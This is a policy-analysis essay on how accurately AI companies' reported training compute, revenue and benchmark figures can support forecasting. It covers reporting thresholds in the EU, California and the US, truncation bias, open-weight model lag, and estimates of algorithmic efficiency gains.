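In distillation, developers train a student model on the outputs of another, usually larger, teacher model. Under the guidelines, a company must count the compute the teacher uses to generate private data for the student, but not the compute used to train the teacher. This is understandable, since one teacher may serve many students and counting its training each time would inflate the total. But if the company never sells the teacher, the compute used to train it, which is the largest item in the table, may not appear in any report.

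Denain and Wu's analysis for Epoch AI, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, identifies a larger gap. Most R&D compute spending goes to work other than final runs, including experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and models that companies never release. A forecast of chip demand based only on final runs would therefore miss most of the relevant compute, and choosing between the Commission's rules and the Forum's would make little difference.

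### The 30 percent margin

The Commission also requires only that an estimate be, in the developer's best judgment, accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure, partly because companies may have to estimate before training ends. The Forum would accept approximations that change the total by less than 5 percent. An engineer who forgets to subtract a fully repeated forward pass reports eight units instead of the six the rules call for. That error is 25 percent of the reported figure, which is within the Commission's margin.

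The margin can greatly distort a single year's growth. If a company reported as high as the margin allows one year and as low as it allows the next, true fourfold growth would look like 2.2-fold growth, and in the reverse order it would look like 7.4-fold. Over three years, the same extremes would make annual growth appear to be between 3.3-fold and 4.9-fold. A company that uses one method every year will tend to repeat its errors, so the range should be narrower in practice.

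### OpenAI's revenue: $70 billion or $50 billion

Forecasters follow AI companies' revenue because it helps pay for compute. The usual measure is annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. In mid-August 2026, Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was about to pass $40 billion. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on September 29 that the figure was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put it at $50 billion.

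OpenAI restated its revenue using Anthropic's accounting method for investors who wanted a direct comparison. The difference between OpenAI's two figures came mainly from how they counted sales through partners such as cloud providers, not from a collapse in sales. If a customer pays $100 through a cloud provider that keeps $16, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $16 expense. For certain partner sales, OpenAI records only its own share, which here would be $84.

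Both methods comply with American accounting rules. The choice depends on which company controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the service. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) quotes the accounting professor Francine McKenna, who says that two companies with the same business model can "come to a different conclusion".

A forecaster who compared the August and September headlines would have calculated growth of 75 percent in about six weeks, but on OpenAI's usual definition it was about 25 percent. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that annualized revenue was still $50 billion at the end of November. A forecaster who had kept the $70 billion figure for September would therefore have calculated a 29 percent fall when revenue had been flat.

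The growth rate in the original story may still have been about right. Sources told Mills that annualized revenue had risen more than 70 percent since the start of July, which implies a starting point of at most $41 billion. The September figures differ by a factor of 1.4, and dividing $41 billion by 1.4 gives $29 billion. That is close to the $27 billion a year implied by the $6.7 billion of revenue that OpenAI reported for the second quarter. OpenAI therefore probably used the wider definition for both the July and September figures.

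The size of the adjustment is harder to explain. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic pays cloud partners about 16 percent of sales made through them, and that these sales made up half its revenue last year. Switching to net figures would lower Anthropic's reported revenue by about 8 percent, within the 6 to 10 percent range a source gave Axios. If OpenAI's partners also kept 16 percent, a $20 billion adjustment would require $125 billion of partner sales, more than the company's entire revenue. Either OpenAI's partners keep a far larger share, or the two figures differ in some other way that nobody has explained. Either way, a forecaster can't use one company's correction factor to convert another's revenue.

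Annualized revenue is an imprecise measure even with a fixed definition. KSL notes that companies often calculate it by multiplying one month's sales by 12, while Landymore says OpenAI adds a projection of how much customers will use its products. A forecaster who extrapolates from OpenAI's figure is therefore partly extrapolating from the company's own forecast.

### Benchmark scores, run twice

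In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which no earlier model had passed 2 percent. Epoch AI, which had developed the benchmark, tested o3 on its release in April 2025 and got about 10 percent.

OpenAI had not necessarily misreported anything. It tested an earlier version of o3, probably with more computing per problem, and on a different selection of problems. Its December chart also included a lower score, close to Epoch AI's, for a more modest setup. A forecaster who wants to know what a laboratory can achieve regardless of expense might use OpenAI's 25 percent, while one who wants to know what customers can buy should use Epoch AI's 10 percent.

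Meta's conduct that same month was less excusable. A version of its Llama 4 Maverick model reached second place on LMArena, a site that ranks models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. Meta had tuned that version for conversation and labeled it experimental. The version it released to the public ranked 32nd. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch.

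Testing many variants and publishing only the highest score biases the published figure upward, even when every test is fair, because the highest score is likely to include a positive random error. Suppose 27 equally good variants get scores that scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will, on average, be about 20 points above the true value.

Testers who didn't build a model can get different scores for it. CAISI, the American government's AI testing center, scored GPT-5.5 at 79 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, while the benchmark's team scored it at 85 percent. So if a developer's score is five or six points above an outsider's, the gap may be due entirely to a difference in test setup rather than bias.

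### How large the bias gets in other industries

Nobody has measured the bias in AI companies' reports to governments, because the reports are few and confidential. Researchers have measured the bias in companies' pollution reports, which they can check against instrument readings.

*US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (Sherwin, Rutherford and colleagues, 2024) compared official US estimates of methane emissions from oil and gas with aircraft surveys. The surveys covered six producing regions with about half of onshore oil output and 29 percent of gas output. Methane losses averaged about 3 percent of the gas produced, roughly three times the government's national estimate, and ranged from 0.75 percent in one survey to 9.6 percent in another.

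The official inventory relies heavily on standard emission factors, which officials multiply by the number of wells, tanks and compressors. Even if every company reports honestly, the total will be too low, because a few enormous leaks dominate emissions and the standard factors capture them poorly. Fewer than 2 percent of well sites produced at least half of all well-site emissions. Compute accounting could fail in the same way if every developer correctly applied a formula that left out a growing activity. The undercount also varies by region, so a forecaster who tripled every official figure would be about right on average but badly wrong for most regions. A single correction applied to every AI company could have the same problem.

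In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied misreporting that was closer to dishonesty. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. The researchers worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants. For a random half of the plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also tied these auditors' pay to accuracy.

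Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution.

The Gujarat auditors had a paying client, a clear limit and little fear that anyone would repeat their measurements. Among developers above 10^25 FLOP, only those slightly above it are in a similar position. The AI Office could therefore check whether many compute estimates fall just below the threshold and few just above it. If so, some of the estimates are probably wrong, or companies are designing models to stay below it.

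### When bias spoils a forecast

A proportional bias in reported figures distorts the growth rate only if the bias changes over time, because a constant one cancels out. In the table, true compute is 100 units in the first year and quadruples annually, to 400 and then 1,600.

| Share of the truth reported | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth, first year | Growth, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
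| Always 70% | 70 | 280 | 1,120 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 100%, then 70% | 100 | 280 | 1,120 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Falls by 30% every year | 100 | 280 | 784 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 70%, then 100% | 70 | 400 | 1,600 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| Always just under a limit of 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Companies that always report 70 percent of the truth do little harm, since the forecaster will merely expect each milestone about three months late.

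If compute grows fourfold a year but reporting falls from 100 to 70 percent after the first year, measured growth is 2.8-fold. A forecaster who extrapolates that rate from year 1 will predict that compute reaches 40,000 units in 4.8 years, when it will actually take 3.3. If companies keep reporting 70 percent, another year of data will reveal most of the mistake because measured growth will return to fourfold. A share that keeps falling at the same rate is worse because measured growth stays at 2.8-fold, and nothing in the series would alert the forecaster.

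The last row applies the Gujarat pattern to a series of figures. When companies report whatever number keeps them under a limit, their figures contain almost no information about growth, and no correction factor can recover that information.

Bias that changes over time is a realistic worry in AI because training methods change quickly. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training, the long first stage of training, made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when lawmakers drafted the EU AI Act. Developers now rely much more on synthetic data, distillation and training for reasoning. If a company reported only pre-training compute while pre-training's share fell from 95 to 60 percent in a year, a fourfold increase in total training compute would appear as a 2.5-fold increase. Regulators can also cause a break in the data. The European Commission says its list of compute that developers may leave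 out could change as technology evolves, and a longer list would immediately lower reported totals.

### What penalties and inside knowledge are worth

Defenders of mandatory reports reply that a company knows things outsiders can only guess, and that the law can punish it for getting them wrong. The Commission's own examples support the first point. To estimate the compute used for one language model, the Commission took 370,000 H100-hours from the developer's published description and assumed that the chips ran at 50 percent of peak speed, which gave 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 35 percent, the estimate would have been 4.6 × 10^23. The developer's engineers could look up the actual speed instead of assuming one.

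Fines under the AI Act can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade site. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, 3 percent is $1.5 billion. The Commission has been able to impose fines only since August 2, 2026, so developers filed the first year's notices without that threat.

A fine deters lying only if someone might discover the lie. With a 2 percent chance of discovery, a $1.5 billion fine has an expected cost of $30 million. The law did not stop Volkswagen from cheating. Audits would make discovery more likely. But large developers have little to gain from lying about compute, because they would be far above the threshold whatever figure they reported. For the training compute of a single frontier model, a report backed by a fine should usually be more accurate than an outside estimate.

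Penalties do much less about definitions, because a company can use a permitted method to get a convenient number without breaking the law. Whenever a definition changes, regulators should make companies report one period under both the old and new definitions, so that forecasters can join the two series. OpenAI did this by accident when it gave investors two revenue figures for September, and their ratio of 1.4 lets anyone convert between them for that month. European developers must already document their assumptions and estimation method, so the AI Office could ask for a second calculation without making them redo all the work.

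## What is lost when only a few firms report

Even when reported figures are accurate and their definitions are settled, they describe only the companies that file them. Lawmakers have deliberately kept coverage (the share of relevant firms and models that a data source includes) low to spare small companies the paperwork. Low coverage matters little for forecasting the size of the largest training run in 2028, because few companies could attempt it. But forecasting how many organizations will be able to build a given model, or at what cost, requires figures from developers that have no duty to report.

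### Who has to report

When the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reporting by companies in the Federal Register (2024), it estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters. The range started at zero because hardly any model then in use had passed 10^26 FLOP. Officials cited an open dataset of large models as evidence, so the government relied on outside estimates to judge how many companies would report to it.

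The rule would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under American law, and anyone located in the United States. A Chinese or French company with no American subsidiary or staff would not have had to file anything.

California's SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only on developers that meet both the $500 million revenue test, which counts affiliates, and a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Legislators raised the revenue test from $100 million and excluded models below the compute threshold to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Brookings estimates that five to eight companies now fall under the law and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The text does not limit the law to Californian developers, and JD Supra expects the state to apply it to companies that sell AI products there.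 But a well-funded laboratory with nothing yet to sell could train the largest model in the world without having to send California a quarterly summary.

Congress is unlikely to change this soon. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

Europe's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers many more developers. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above it, from 12 developers. Five of the 12 were outside the United States: ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu in China, Mistral in France and Aramco in Saudi Arabia. Only two of the 33 models had estimates above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 was speculative. Another eight, all from OpenAI and Google, had no numerical estimate and might also have passed 10^26. Moving the threshold from 10^25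 to 10^26 would therefore have cut the list from 12 developers to between two and four, all American.

None of the 33 models is Microsoft's, although Brookings counts the company as covered in California. Outsiders evidently don't know exactly who has to report. They could count the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires large developers to publish, but a company may also publish one voluntarily.

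### How many models will pass 10^26 FLOP

In May 2025 Epoch AI projected how many notable models would exceed various compute thresholds. It first estimated the compute of each year's largest training run from the cost of the cluster, the computing speed each dollar buys, and the length of the run. It then used the pattern from 2010 to 2024 to estimate the distribution of other models' compute relative to the largest run, and adjusted that distribution for the number of models it expected near the frontier, meaning those with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. Finally, it projected the total number of notable models per year, drew that many from the adjusted distribution, and counted those above each threshold.

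The first model in the dataset above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. The median scenario extends past trends and reaches a total of about 10 such models by the start of 2026 and 30 by the start of 2027. The other two scenarios are plausible extremes.

| Scenario | Cost of largest cluster, 2030 | Models near the frontier, 2030 | Above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | Above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
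|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | 80 | 528 |

These figures are based on judgment as well as trends. The researchers first put the median cluster at about $300 billion, then lowered that estimate because the electricity needed to train all the projected models looked unrealistic.

In tests on past data, the method's forecasts of the number of new models in 2024 were off by an average of 5 across four thresholds with data through 2022, and by 8.5 with data through 2019. Errors of that size hardly matter for a total of 235, but they are serious for a threshold that only a few models have passed.

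The projection counts models, which is its main limitation for estimating how many companies will report. Thirty models could come from five companies that trained six each. Epoch AI's researchers list the number of developers as a topic for future work.

### The missing count for 2026

There seems to be no public count for 2026 to compare with the projection. Epoch AI publishes capability scores but no training compute figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released in the first half of the year. Its estimate for GPT-5, released in August 2025, is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. It labels this estimate "speculative", meaning it could be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction, so GPT-5 may be above or below 10^26 FLOP.

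In September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still the one for Grok 4, a model from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer that matched Grok-3's 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in February 2025 would have reached about 6 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, twelve times the largest known run.

It is more likely that outsiders can no longer see the largest training runs than that growth has slowed. The largest known data center, which Amazon operates for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. Running for 90 days at 40 percent of peak speed, it could perform about 2.2 × 10^27 operations, more than four times as many as Grok 4's training used. A larger run is therefore possible, but it may not have happened, since a company may divide a data center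 among many jobs.

Reports from a few firms would be very useful for tracking growth in frontier training compute. If each of the five to eight companies in California's group stated the compute of its largest run, an official could tell within minutes whether that growth had continued.

### How a threshold distorts growth

The same official could get a badly wrong estimate by averaging the reports. Statisticians call a data source truncated when it leaves out every value below a cutoff, so the remaining values no longer represent the whole group.

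Suppose three developers' largest models have log10 compute of 25.0, 25.5 and 26.2, where 26 means 10^26 FLOP. Each developer increases its compute fourfold in a year, which adds 0.6 to the log. Developers report only models above 26.

| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C | Average of all three | Average of reported models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 25.0 | 25.5 | 26.2 | 25.57 | 26.2 |
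| Year 2 | 25.6 | 26.1 | 26.8 | 26.17 | 26.45 |
| Apparent growth | 4-fold | 4-fold | 4-fold | 4-fold | 1.8-fold |

In year 1 only C reports. In year 2 B crosses the threshold and reports too, and its lower figure holds the average to 26.45. The average therefore rises by only 0.25 on the log10 scale, or 1.8-fold, even though every figure is accurate and every developer grew fourfold.

Some other summaries are also wrong. Total reported compute grows 4.8-fold because B's whole model enters the total at once. The number of reporting developers doubles, although there were three developers throughout. The largest reported model gives the right answer because C was above the threshold in both years.

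More data would help only slowly. In year 3, A also crosses the threshold, and the reported average grows about twofold. It grows fourfold in year 4, when all three developers have reported for two years in a row. In a real industry, new developers keep arriving just above the threshold, so the average may always understate growth.

A forecaster can avoid the problem by comparing each developer only with itself, or by following the largest model. The Commerce rule would have made the first method easier. A company that had reported once but had nothing more above the thresholds would have had to confirm this for each of the next seven quarters, so officials could have told whether it had stopped training large models or forgotten to file.

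### What a few firms can and can't show

Computing capacity is concentrated enough that reports from a few firms can cover most of it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A forecaster who tracked only those five would have overstated the growth of the world total by about 7 percent a year, a small error given how fast capacity is growing.

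It is harder to tell from these reports how much compute a given capability requires, because the firms that must report are the ones that use the most, while the requirement depends on the developer that can reach the capability with the least. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148 on the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, an aggregate of many benchmarks, and Grok 4 scores 147. But Epoch estimates Kimi's training compute at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about one eighty-sixth of Grok 4's. Both estimates are rough, and the true gap could be far smaller. A forecaster who knew only the reports filed at 10^26 FLOP would still conclude that this level of capability required about as much compute as Grok 4 used, although Moonshot probably reached it six months later with a small fraction of that amount.

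The error is largest for China, because Chinese developers may be exempt from reporting both because of where they are and because their models are too small. DeepSeek-V3.2, Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 were each trained with an estimated 4 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about half of Europe's threshold and a twentieth of California's, so neither would cover these models even if every developer sold them in both places. Methods that let developers build capable models below a threshold make such cases more common. Europe's requirement to keep a technical file has no such threshold, but these models may be exempt from it as free and open-source.

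### How far open-weight models trail

The three Chinese models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the weights for anyone to download and run. The delay between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model of similar ability is therefore a rough measure of how soon a capability spreads beyond the companies that report.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the institute's estimates of this delay. The estimated average was around three months in October 2025, and four months in May 2026 for models released since January. The four-month delay corresponds to 8 points on the capabilities index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The delay was longer for particular skills, at about seven months on a September 2026 test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly and six to seven months on a cyber index in October.

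These figures do not show that the delay is growing, because they measure different abilities. The overall average delay may also be too low if open-weight developers tune their models more closely to public benchmarks. At the pace METR measured, a four-month delay means a 2.2-fold difference in time horizon, and a seven-month delay means a 3.8-fold difference.

Even the longer delay is short for anyone worried about misuse. GLM-5.3, which had the highest score of any open-weight model on the cyber index in October, comes from Z.ai, a Chinese company that the Commerce rule would not have covered. Later that month, Epoch AI reported that the model had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

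The best argument for having only a few companies report is that a forecaster can add the delay of four to seven months to the date they reach a capability and estimate when everyone else will have it. This works as long as the delay is stable, but only outsiders who test models from both groups can measure the delay, so the reports would not be enough by themselves.

The estimates also measure the delay between public releases. If leading developers finish training five months before they release a model and open-weight developers release theirs immediately, the real delay is nine to twelve months. It could lengthen further if leading companies keep their best models internal, because other developers could no longer train on those models' outputs.

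The firms that don't report are also not the same group as the firms that release open-weight models. OpenAI and Google, which do report, have published open-weight models, while Alibaba, which doesn't, keeps some of its strongest models closed.

### Gaps in the open datasets

Open datasets omit a different set of models. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP. Only 156 met its criteria for notability, and it had specific compute estimates for 84 of those. Counting only those 84 would have underestimated the number of models at that scale by a factor of almost four.

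Coverage is much better near the frontier, where a model usually qualifies for inclusion on its cost or its benchmark results. Even there, Epoch AI listed 22 models that it thought were below 10^25 FLOP but could not rule out, in addition to the 33 it placed above that threshold.

The notability criteria can also bias comparisons between large and small models. According to Epoch AI, a model qualifies if it advanced the state of the art, gathered more than 1,000 citations, had over a million monthly users, was historically significant or cost more than $1 million to develop. An expensive model therefore qualifies however well it performs, while a cheap one usually has to be exceptionally good or popular. A forecaster who fitted performance to compute across the notable models would probably overestimate what small training runs typically achieve.

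These gaps are easier to correct than those in confidential reports, because the institute publishes its criteria and anyone can propose a missing model. The dataset also includes foreign developers and models far below any legal threshold. Mandatory reports are still the better source for undisclosed models.

### The price of wider coverage

Lowering the reporting thresholds would reduce truncation but bring in companies that can less easily afford to report. In October 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to a draft federal bill that would set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he argued that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

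That is an exaggeration, but the number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is rising fast. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 of them by the end of 2028. The Commerce Department expected its own reports to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, or at least 333 hours each if there were 15. That is two months of one person's time, a much heavier burden for a startup than for a large developer.

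Most of those hours would have gone to questions about security and safety tests, which trend forecasters do not need answered. Regulators could keep the full report for the largest developers and ask smaller ones to report only the compute and end date of their largest training run each year. Statistical agencies take a similar approach in other industries, surveying every large firm but only a sample of small ones. Requiring the shorter report from developers above 10^24 FLOP would remove most of the truncation among domestic firms. Foreign developers with no sales or staff in the country would still be missing, and forecasters would need outside estimates or intelligence to follow them.

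## Why a fixed compute threshold changes meaning over time

A reporting threshold of 10^24 FLOP would cover models like Kimi K2.5 today. In three years the same threshold would cover quite different models, because developers will get more capability out of 10^24 operations and more developers will be able to afford that much compute. This change matters more to regulators than to forecasters, and critics cite it as a reason to abandon compute thresholds. Forecasters should worry more about what happens to their data when lawmakers change a threshold.

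### The argument from efficiency

The critics' argument has three premises:

1. A compute threshold stands for a level of capability that lawmakers want to watch.
2. Algorithmic efficiency rises, so developers need less compute each year to reach that level.
3. The threshold stays the same.

It follows that developers will eventually build models with that capability without crossing the threshold. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the compute needed after t years is

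C(t) = C₀ / g^t,

where C₀ is the compute needed at the start. With g at 3, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP needs 10^25 after about 2.1 years. A model that had it would then fall a factor of ten short of California's threshold.

The second premise is hard to dispute, although nobody knows g well. The first is weaker, because laws rarely specify the capability they target. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that the EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. That standard rises whenever the best models improve. A compute threshold needs to rise over time if the law targets the most advanced models, but fall if it targets a fixed danger, such as a model's ability to help a novice make a biological weapon.

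### Growth in training runs

The threshold has to rise because training runs keep growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that they grow fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer whose largest run only just meets a threshold will exceed it tenfold 17 months later.

As AI chips become more cost-effective, companies far from the frontier cross a fixed threshold too. The performance a dollar of AI chips buys has grown about 49 percent a year since 2023, so a training run of fixed size gets about a third cheaper each year. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model above 10^26 FLOP, but several have since passed that threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass Europe's 10^25 FLOP threshold in the coming months.

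Europe's threshold of 10^25 FLOP dates from 2023. If g is 3, a threshold that tracked a fixed capability would have fallen to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP after three years. One that tracked the largest training runs would have risen to 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP, more than 3,000 times the first figure, so no single threshold could have tracked both.

The largest training runs do not always produce the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). A threshold that followed the best-performing models would have risen much more slowly than one that followed the largest training runs.

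### How fast efficiency rises

The usual estimate, about threefold a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and others fitted a statistical model to language models released between 2012 and 2023. Newer estimates vary widely.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first had to deal with the short life of benchmarks, which often stop distinguishing between models within a year or two. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

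score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 100 percent, and α sets how steeply scores climb. They fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which put all the models on one scale, even those that had no benchmark in common.

They then needed to separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods. Within each of three families of Meta's Llama models, the developer used one recipe at several sizes, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). Frontier models gained a further 0.297 units a year that compute did not explain. The yearly efficiency gain is therefore

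g = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The result depends heavily on which model family the 0.168 comes from, and each family has only four models. Llama 2 alone gives a g of 4, which means the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in 20 months. Llama 3.1 alone gives a g of 20, which shortens that to nine months.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. For each level of capability, it finds the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them, and fits a line to their compute over time. The compute required falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average. These figures measure catch-up, meaning how quickly developers can reduce the compute needed to reach an existing capability. Catch-up matters for a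 fixed threshold because the threshold fails when later developers can reach the same capability with compute below it.

Each line is noisy because it has only a few models on it. The yearly gain ranges from twofold to nearly 30,000-fold across MIRI's capability levels. A critic commenting on the post argued that this spread made the method unreliable, and that later models may be better tuned to benchmarks. But the critic also predicted that the compute needed for one level would fall about 13-fold over the following year, so the two sides disagreed less than their exchange suggests.

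| Source | Method | Yearly gain g | Years for 10^26 FLOP to fall to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Statistical model, 2012–2023 | 3 (1.5 to 64) | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmarks and compute estimates | 6 (1 to 50) | 1.3 |
| MIRI | Least compute at each capability level | 16 to 60 | 0.8 to 0.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1 | 3.1 |
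| Patel and Han | Small experiments, 2019–2025 | 1.57 (1.49 to 1.65) | 5.1 |
| Epoch AI | One researcher's judgment | 10 (2 to 50) | 1.0 |

The last three rows come from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) and *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026). The ranges in brackets are not all of the same kind. For example, Patel and Han's range covers one standard error and excludes much of what could be wrong with a small experiment.

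The tenfold figure in Anson Ho's Epoch AI piece is his rough personal best guess, and it includes training after the main run. His main complaint is that researchers need each model's training compute, capability and release date to estimate g from existing models, but often don't know the compute. With so few models to compare, an odd pair can produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used perhaps a fifth of the compute, which implies that efficiency improves by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, a year.

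Developers know all three of these facts about their own models. If they reported them for every model above a low threshold, researchers could narrow the range for g considerably and learn how fast the threshold was losing its meaning.

### Gains that depend on scale

The formula also assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most innovations saved little compute, and the proportion saved was the same at every size tested. Together they reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

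The exception was the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM design after 2017. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to about 10^22 FLOP, the scale of a notable model in 2023, the researchers estimated that the switch to early Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. Developers gained another factor of 3.7 when they learned to increase training data in step with model size. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of the efficiency gains in the reconstruction.

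This makes g depend on the starting point. A series of ever-larger modern models shows efficiency gains of 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but no yearly gain when measured against ordinary Transformers. Europe's lawmakers set their threshold in 2023, when every leading language model was already a Transformer. If all later progress had come from scaling up Transformers, the compute needed for a 2023 capability would not have fallen, and the threshold would have kept its meaning. An estimate of g that starts in 2012 is therefore weak evidence of how fast the meaning of a 2023 threshold is changing.

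Later progress came from better data and training recipes as well as scale. Patel and Han trained models with each year's best-known public recipe and public dataset, using up to 10^19 FLOP. From 2019 to 2025, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Better data can help even developers who never train a large model.

Both sets of experiments used very little compute. Patel and Han's largest runs used a millionth of Europe's threshold, and they expect some recipes to matter more at larger scale and careful data filtering to matter less. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their LSTM results by about five orders of magnitude. The low figures from both are still a good reason not to assume that a tenfold or twentyfold gain a year applies everywhere. For models near today's thresholds, a reasonable working assumption is that the compute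 needed for a given capability falls tenfold in between nine months and three years.

### Capability that training compute misses

A model can also gain capability in ways that add little or nothing to its training compute. The most important of these in the past two years has been post-training, the work developers do after pre-training. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. Developers then found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, could teach models to reason at length before answering.

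Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer match a given performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model that cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could be replaced by an equally good one that cost $20 million and $2 million, which cuts the total by a factor of nine. Counting post-training toward the threshold, as the European Commission does, would not correct for this, because the developer has used less compute in total.

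GPT-5 is probably an example of a fixed compute threshold changing meaning. OpenAI had used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered GPT generation than for the one before, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5, released a few months earlier. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and could improve a smaller model faster than it could learn to post-train a large one. A forecaster who ranked the two models by training compute would have wrongly placed GPT-5 below GPT-4.5.

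This was probably a one-time saving. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1 percent of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after eight months, and total compute would then grow about as fast as post-training compute. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. Outsiders can't easily check this because the largest training runs have become hard to observe.

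Developers can also use more compute when a model answers, by letting it reason for longer or having it try a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each answer can make up for a hundredfold cut in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could then do some tasks that would otherwise require one trained with 10^26. In mathematics and coding, they estimate that training compute could be cut 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold by using 100,000 to a million times as much compute per answer.

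*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the American, European and British threshold schemes and found that none attaches any duty to how much is spent running a model. Cost limits this gap in ordinary use, because a company can't afford to spend 1,000 times as much on every question its chatbot receives. But someone looking for a single valuable flaw in a bank's software might pay that much. Training compute is therefore a better guide to what a model's ordinary users will see than to the worst thing the model can do.

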